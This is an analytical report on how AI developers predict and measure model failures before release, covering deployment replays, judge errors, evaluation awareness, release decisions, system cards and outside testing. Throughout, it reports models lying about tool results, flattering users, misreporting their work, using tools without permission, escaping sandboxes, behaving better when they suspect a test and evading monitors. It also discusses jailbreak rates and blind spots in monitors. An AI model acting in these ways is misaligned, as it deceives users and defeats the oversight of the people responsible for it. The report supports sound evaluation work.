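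The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four is a small number to test a screener on. A screener with 47% recall would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what the incidents looked like before it designed the search. The first scan looked only for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that lied about its work without going online.

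Other outputs have also gone unscreened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published a month after the July review, that it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents.

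## Replaying real conversations to predict failures after release

Deployment simulation takes its test prompts from real conversations with an earlier model, so that they resemble what users will send after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on OpenAI's models and compares the predicted failure rates with those in real use.

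### How a replay works

Suppose a user asked an older model about savings accounts, read the answer and then wrote, "Work out the interest over five years." The software deletes everything after that message and has the candidate model write the next answer.

Williams and colleagues replay a random sample of recent user messages through the unreleased model. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They then finalize a judge's instructions for each failure on the list. The forecast for each failure is the share of replayed answers that the judge labels as that failure. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same judges on its real conversations and compare the two rates.

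Each replay produces only one answer, so it doesn't show how users would react to the candidate model. The sample includes long conversations, but the older model wrote the earlier answers in them. A replay could therefore miss the candidate model's tendency to give in gradually to pressure if the older model did not give in. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

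### The conversations and the failures

The study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the researchers used them. The researchers excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use. The replays would not reveal failures that occur mainly with uploaded documents.

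For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate and harassment, and nine involved the model's conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge for all 20.

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing tests, whose difficult prompts come from real conversations where earlier models failed. These tests covered nine of the content categories. The other forecast assumed that each failure would be as common in the new model as in the previous one.

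### Predicting increases and decreases

The simplest prediction is whether a failure will become more or less common. Nine categories and three new models gave 27 cases in which to compare replays against difficult prompts.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Replays correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

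The result of 12 against 7 is less decisive than it looks because three of the six misses for difficult prompts were ties. All three concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer in the test, so there was no difference to base a prediction on. Without those three cases, the replays were right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The remaining gap comes from two cases, both about helping with violent crime.

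Tied scores are still a weakness of the difficult prompts. Extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but both models scored perfectly on these prompts, so the test couldn't predict the increase. For the smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

### Predicting the rates themselves

According to OpenAI, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and true rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

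This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change. Both methods also had a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The following table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 answers.

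| Failure | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and the judge finds *K* failures in *N* real answers, the score is

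−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*,

and lower is better. The replays scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replays about two thirds of the time. The study therefore gives no evidence that replays beat the simplest forecast overall.

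A few categories largely determined this result. The replays' gain on lying about tools roughly offset their loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

The replay forecast was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The researchers point out that replays therefore did better where it mattered. But a forecast of no change had to be wrong in categories selected because they changed, so almost any other method would look better on them.

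Before release, a developer knows only which changes the replays predict. The GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the replays predicted a fall but the rate rose, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. Comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one should help, since it cancels errors that affect both equally. OpenAI used this comparison for the predictions of direction and has continued to use it since.

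### Why the calculator hacking forecast failed

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool and presents this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and prompts matched real use, any large difference had to come from how they generated the answers. Most of the largest errors, including this one, remained. If the replays had matched real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replays with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

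OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later check in which GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct, though several of the misconduct errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol replayed GPT-5.5's conversations. The behaviour may have disappeared, but the last time replays suggested it had almost disappeared, it turned out to be three times as common as before.

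Users and settings also change while a model is in use. A model's rates often varied more from week to week than they differed from the next model's, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods, hoping to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

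### The preregistration and its changes

Researchers who see the results first can, even unintentionally, choose the comparison that favors their method. To prevent this, they can preregister a study by publicly recording their predictions and statistical tests in advance. Williams and colleagues preregistered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026. After OpenAI released the model, they made the replays more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20. They report that nobody on the team looked at the results from real use until the next day.

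They then found an error in the program that turned difficult-prompt scores into forecasts, and discovered that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the replays look better by comparison. The table gives the *p*-value for each set of forecasts. A small value would be evidence that replays are better.

| Forecasts | Replays against no change | Replays against difficult prompts |
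|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were made before the release, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are still useful evidence if the team knew nothing about how GPT-5.4 was behaving in public. But the model had been in use for weeks by then, and readers have to take the team's word that it didn't know. The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers say this result should not count as confirming their prediction, because they corrected the data after seeing the results.

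The baseline for comparison, a forecast from scores on difficult prompts, was also rather weak. The team made this forecast by fitting a line for each category through only three earlier models. For help with nonviolent crime, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the outcomes existed, and those two models account for nine of the 13 large changes in the comparison of directions. The team deserves credit for publishing the amendment and for making corrections that hurt its own method. OpenAI's announcement was less forthcoming. It called the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered but did not mention the amendment or the failure to beat the assumption of no change.

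OpenAI has also had trouble repeating the check after release. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast, for example, that 0.056% of the model's answers would count as harassment, and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, the replay process had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare those forecasts with real use. Running the old version alongside the new one for a few months would have avoided this problem.

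### Finding new kinds of failure

The audit for unknown failures may be the more valuable part of the method. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that running their audit on replays of GPT-5's conversations would have caught it before release. But this was a single, fairly common failure that they already knew about.

The researchers also predicted that the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations would find no new kind of misaligned conduct at a rate above 0.0029%, or 1 in 35,000 answers. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that happened at least 10 times in about 700,000 answers. A failure with a true rate of 10 in 700,000 would often occur fewer than 10 times by chance, so they set the threshold about twice as high. A failure at the threshold rate should occur about 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. If there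 were up to ten new kinds of failure at that rate, the chance that any of them would occur fewer than 10 times is at most 5%.

The audit found none. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the audit never overlooks a failure with 10 examples, and one success with calculator hacking is weak evidence for that. The replays before release also used fewer conversations. With 200,000, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1 in 10,000.

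### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because the model might behave better in a test than with real users. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also screened GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and, separately, for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

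| Measure | Real use | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The model recognized traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying to see what ChatGPT could do.

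A test that is easy to recognise doesn't always affect the model's reasoning. In one set of questions about scientific literature, the separate copy classed 99.7% of conversations as tests, yet GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned testing or grading. Thoughts about grading seemed to matter a great deal in tests for reward hacking, where another judge rated their average effect on the model's decisions at 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was under 0.1 in both replays and real use.

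Replays therefore seem to avoid most of the problem, but this was a favourable case because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. Before a release, the candidate model is given earlier answers by a different model, and it might detect that they differ from what it would have written.

GPT-5.2 mentioned alignment tests less often in replays than in real use. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the model tends to become suspicious after unexpected events, such as tool errors. If ordinary replays contain fewer of these events, they also omit some of the situations that make the model suspicious in real use.

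### Replaying work that uses tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may read files, change them and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. By the time of the replay, those files may have changed or disappeared. Giving an untested model access to the real systems would also be reckless, since it might delete the data that the test is supposed to protect.

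OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate model issues a command, this simulator writes a plausible response. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

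GPT-5.4 tested how realistic the simulation was by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and guessing which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. At 50%, GPT-5.4 would be unable to tell them apart, though a better judge might still be able to.

A later test shows some sign of this. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it used that newer model as the judge, and the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42% of cases. Either the simulator had become less convincing or the judge had become better at detecting it.

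The same replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. The match is encouraging, but OpenAI does not give the figures.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To test whether outsiders could predict failures using public ones, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public. The predicted failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

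*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of failure. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

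The predictions were much worse for six kinds of failure connected with tools and longer tasks, with errors about 37 times larger by one measure. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because the judge could no longer see the doubts that the model had left out of its answer.

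Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that both covered, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. Petri looks for severe misconduct, which WildChat conversations rarely prompt, so both rankings may mainly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

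### Whether the judges were right

Williams and colleagues used the same judges for the forecasts and for real use. This is the right way to test the replays, because with different judges nobody could tell whether the model or the measurement had changed. But the judges' mistakes affect both the forecasts and the results measured in real use, so the two can match even if both are wrong.

Suppose a judge catches 80% of a certain failure and wrongly flags 50 in every 100,000 normal answers. In the replays, the model fails 5 times in 100,000 answers, so the judge flags about 54. In real use, the model fails 10 times in 100,000, and the judge flags about 58. The forecast appears to be wrong by only 7%, although the model fails twice as often in real use. If the judge caught none of these failures, it would flag about 50 answers in both cases, and the forecast would appear even more accurate.

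The low rates in the study limit the number of false alarms. A judge that flags 12 answers in 100,000 can't have wrongly flagged more than 12, but without human labels there is no way to tell how many of those flags were right. The researchers reused judges that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards and report no recall or precision for any of the 20 categories.

OpenAI's system cards show that the judges make mistakes. OpenAI says that its judge for fabricated facts has lower precision than the others. It suspects that removing personal details from conversations to protect users' privacy makes some true statements look invented. False alarms may explain part of the large error in the forecast for fabricated facts. In a separate test with difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 seemed to have become worse on hate, but staff found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text,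 which OpenAI's policies allow.

Judges can also underrate a failure that their instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this on the judge that monitors its internal coding agents and rates their misconduct from 0 to 4. When researchers removed the description of a type of misconduct from the judge's instructions, the judge still gave a 2 or higher to 95% of the cases that had previously received a 3. But it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. A new kind of serious misconduct could therefore receive a 2 both before and after release. The rates measured before and after release would then agree, but few people would read the examples.

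Changes in a model's reasoning can also mislead judges that rely on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra behaved better in several other tests, so much of the improvement is probably real. But if part of it comes from reasoning that reveals less, the same judge would record the same drop in flags after release, so people would have to check a sample of the unflagged tasks against what Astra actually did, such as which files it deleted and which passwords it used.

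## Using the results to decide on release

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge how much failure is acceptable, as well as measure how often the model fails. Each kind of failure needs its own limit, because one invented citation in 10,000 answers may be tolerable in a general chatbot, but one working weapon recipe in 10,000 would not be. The developer should set these limits before the results arrive, while nobody has a reason to choose a limit just because the model meets it.

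### Limits set in advance

The developer also has to decide how to handle uncertainty in the estimated failure rate. Suppose it will accept at most one failure of a certain kind in 10,000 answers. It tests 50,000 answers, and people confirm three failures. The estimated rate is 0.6 in 10,000, which is below the limit, but with only three failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.55 in 10,000. If it had found 12 failures in 200,000 answers, the estimate would be the same, but the developer could put the true rate below 0.97 in 10,000 with the same confidence. Requiring that stronger evidence means testing four times as many answers. Before calculating either bound, the developer has to correct the figures for the screener's errors.

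OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets levels in advance for the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

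These levels concern what a model can do, not how often its answers are wrong, and reaching one leads to more safeguards rather than a ban. According to OpenAI's system card for its November 2026 models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The word "sufficiently" leaves much to the judgment of the people who decide on release.

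Anthropic's thresholds have drawn a similar complaint. In one test of Claude Mythos 5.2, teams worked on biology problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the conclusion but asks what number would have crossed the threshold, and calls such assessments "a function of vibes". A developer that can't name a number could still write down, before testing, what result would change its mind.

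### Comparison with the previous model

For everyday failures, developers often simply ask whether the new model is worse than the one it replaces. The December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 shows why they need to ask this for each category of content. OpenAI scored two versions of the model on 11 categories, with higher scores being better. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, in points out of 100, for five of these categories and for the average of all 11.

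| Kind of content | Change, Instant version | Change, Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | −9.5 | +9.9 |
| Harassment | −6.6 | +11.0 |
| Illicit requests | −2.6 | +9.7 |
| Mental health | +11.2 | +23.1 |
| Emotional reliance | −0.7 | +17.0 |
| Average of all 11 | −0.6 | +7.6 |

The Thinking version improved in ten categories and kept a perfect score in the other. The Instant version's average hardly changed, but only because a large gain on mental health offset losses in other categories, including a drop from 89.7 to 80.2 on hate.

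Whether a drop like that could be due to chance depends on the number of prompts. If each score came from 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, and the drop might be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the margin would be about three points, and the drop would almost certainly be real. OpenAI says only, in a note under the scores, that the tests are subject to some variation.

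The note also explains that the scores for older models come from their latest versions, so they may differ from those published at launch. Retesting the old model is better than copying its old scores, since the test or the judge may have changed. But if the old model got worse after launch, the new one is being compared with a lower score, so printing both the launch and retest scores would help.

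A real drop in the score doesn't always mean the model is worse. For example, GPT-5.5's low score on hate came from permitted translations. Before anyone acts on a drop, people should read flagged answers from both models, ideally in mixed order and without knowing which model wrote each one. They may find false alarms, a rule that needs rewriting, or a failure that the developer has to fix.

### Fixing the model and testing it again

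OpenAI found a failure of the last kind in its GPT-6.2 models, which had become easier to jailbreak. According to the card quoted by thezvi, the company adjusted the two models' refusals for high-risk requests, which thezvi considers a partial remedy. Such a change can easily increase over-refusal, so the developer has to rerun the tests with harmless requests as well as those with attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported improvement on both kinds of test, which is more convincing than a gain on either alone.

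Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the one most people can use, has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing these safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than they had with Fable 5.1. The drop could reflect fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, so it can't confirm Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. Running the same set of attacks against the old and new safeguards could test that claim.

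Business Standard reports that Anthropic's recommendations distinguish between observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, and causal tests, which examine whether a particular change made the difference. To show that a fix worked, the developer should give the same prompts to the model with and without it. Otherwise, something else that changed between versions may have caused the improvement.

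Repeated testing also gives a bad model more chances to pass. Suppose a model is slightly too unsafe to release, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it anyway. If the developer retrains it ten times without making any real difference, and tests it each time, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The developer can reduce this risk by saving a set of prompts for the last test and using it once.

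That last test should cover the version the public will get, with the same safeguards, standing instructions and serving software. A score for only one layer of protection can mislead. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for Sol apparently covers only the model's own refusals, so it understates the protection in place, because OpenAI also used classifiers that would have stopped some of the remaining requests. A score can also overstate protection. Fable's results could do so if applied to Mythos, whose users do not get all of Fable's protection.

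Outside testers may get an early version of a model. METR recently estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi notes that the version of Mythos 5.2's underlying model METR had access to was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing an early version can help find dangerous abilities, but it is a poor way to estimate the released model's failure rate.

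### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic, or overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It is also unusually frank about how the company decided to release the update.

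OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence. Automated tests measured maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Staff who knew the company's rules for model behaviour spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the update while OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

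The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The company had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease. It released the new version, mainly because of the user trial, and now calls this "the wrong call".

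The good numbers were weaker evidence than they appeared. As part of the update, OpenAI had begun rewarding the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and the user trial also counted thumbs-up ratings. The model would therefore have done well in the trial whether its answers were better or just more flattering. The automated tests did not measure flattery, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence of whether the model had become more flattering.

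The testers' comments were also vague, so a company might understandably hesitate to hold back an update over them. Screening works best when a person notices something odd and a program then counts how often it happens. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, written a rubric for flattery and had a judge compare the old and new versions on the same prompts. At the 2026 price of 2.5 cents a judgement, judging 10,000 answers from each version would cost about $500.

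By Sunday, April 27, after about two days of public use, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The company also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked good when tested separately, which is another reason to test the final version.

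OpenAI promised to let hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems block a launch, even if its only evidence was indirect measurements or people's impressions. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done.

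*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions in some tests. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the model also used outside tools and services without asking permission.

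Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and preventing laziness, which here means giving up when the task becomes difficult. A model that never gives up may also ignore restrictions meant to stop it. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so a developer that tested only whether it finished its tasks, and not whether it stayed within scope, would have recorded an improvement.

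OpenAI kept the underlying base model. It planned to investigate the cause and retrain with rewards for the right behaviour. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work.

According to the system card, both GPT-6.2 models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Accurate reporting was one of the two things GPT-6.1 Astra had failed on. GPT-6.2 Astra may well report much more accurately than GPT-6.1 Astra but still less accurately than GPT-6 Astra. Jain's statement gave neither a failure rate nor a limit, so outsiders can't tell by how much GPT-6.1 Astra failed or GPT-6.2 Astra passed.

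In both cases, a model had improved on one measure and become worse on another. OpenAI released the first model in 2025 and held back the second in 2026. The different decisions don't prove that OpenAI learned from its mistake, because the evidence also differed. The concerns about GPT-4o were testers' impressions, while GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests designed to detect its faults, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2026 decision shows that OpenAI will delay a flagship model over bad test results, but not that it would now do so because a few testers felt uneasy.

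### Reviews at several stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage, so release is no longer the only point at which it can fail. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

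During research, the model runs in isolation with no live internet access, and OpenAI tests this isolation by having other strong models try to break out. Employees then use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, reports that at this stage staff can connect the model to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages and code. OpenAI therefore relies more on real-time monitoring and on the model's good behaviour.

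Under this arrangement, a monitor that reads the logs of training runs and employees' tasks screens outputs long before a release test, and its findings can stop a model early. On September 20, a model in training got limited internet access through a fault in the system that looks up web addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built controls that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

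Employees are not typical users, though. They presumably ask for a lot of code and little advice about grief or medicine, so months of internal use might not reveal a failure like GPT-4o's. The reviews also cover the model's reasoning, and OpenAI measures how easily a monitor can detect misconduct from it. This has become more important because GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

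OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but this wording leaves unclear which ones must be.

### What system cards report

Some results in the system cards for these models are fairly easy to interpret. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping the sandbox. The model used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

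With 1,800 scenarios, chance could easily explain the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%, but not the fall from 21%. Screener error is probably a small problem here too, because a program can check the log of which files a model opened. Omissions from a model's report, such as the obstacles the GPT-6.2 models left out, are harder to detect because a judge has to compare the report with everything that happened and decide what was worth mentioning.

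When a failure count depends on a judge, readers need the judge's error rates on the new model's answers to correct the failure rate. They cannot correct it using only a general warning that one judge is less precise than the others, such as OpenAI's warning about fabricated facts.

According to Business Standard, Google's model cards for Gemini cover content safety and advanced capabilities in separate assessments, and the company combines automated tests with manual red-teaming by specialists. A reader also needs to know whether the specialists checked the automated flags or ran separate attacks, because only checking the flags reveals how often the screener was wrong.

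OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their newest models seem more aware of being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% could therefore partly reflect good behaviour that occurs only when a model thinks it is being tested. thezvi suspects something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results. OpenAI's own broader tests showed a slight decline, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The model may have held back when it recognised a test, but the two sets of tests may also have measured different skills.

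Developers can improve a card after publishing it. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and revised it six days later. In the revision, OpenAI identified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, which helps readers judge whether the model could have learned to pass them. OpenAI added that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

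### Legal and political pressure

Companies increasingly present their testing as a way of meeting legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The framework reflects the company's own reading of its obligations. It builds on the Preparedness Framework, which deals with the most serious risks, so it is unlikely to set a limit for flattery or invented citations.

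In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. California sued the company in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. If these cases go ahead, records of who saw which test results, and when, may matter as much as the results.

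### What independent testers add

An outside tester can apply one method to models from several companies, which is not possible with system cards. Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models by early December 2026. It keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them. The table shows how often a single jailbreak attempt got a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, and how often a model cheated on ordinary tasks.

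| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

An attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent and each had a 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean that a determined person will fail. The cheating figures are averages over only 25 scenarios, so a different set could change them noticeably. Gray Swan also found that another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs and scored 17.0% on its test for sycophancy.

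Artificial Analysis launched its safety index on December 1 alongside a list of risks drawn up with Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. Deception and sycophancy are on the list but will be measured only in later versions of the index. The current version would therefore have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 and much of what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. Some of the partners build models themselves, so they have an interest in what the index measures.

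Both trackers rely only on what a model writes, but OpenAI has begun to give a few outside organizations more access. On November 16, 2026, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors with access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce's work is the closest to screening, since it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developer.

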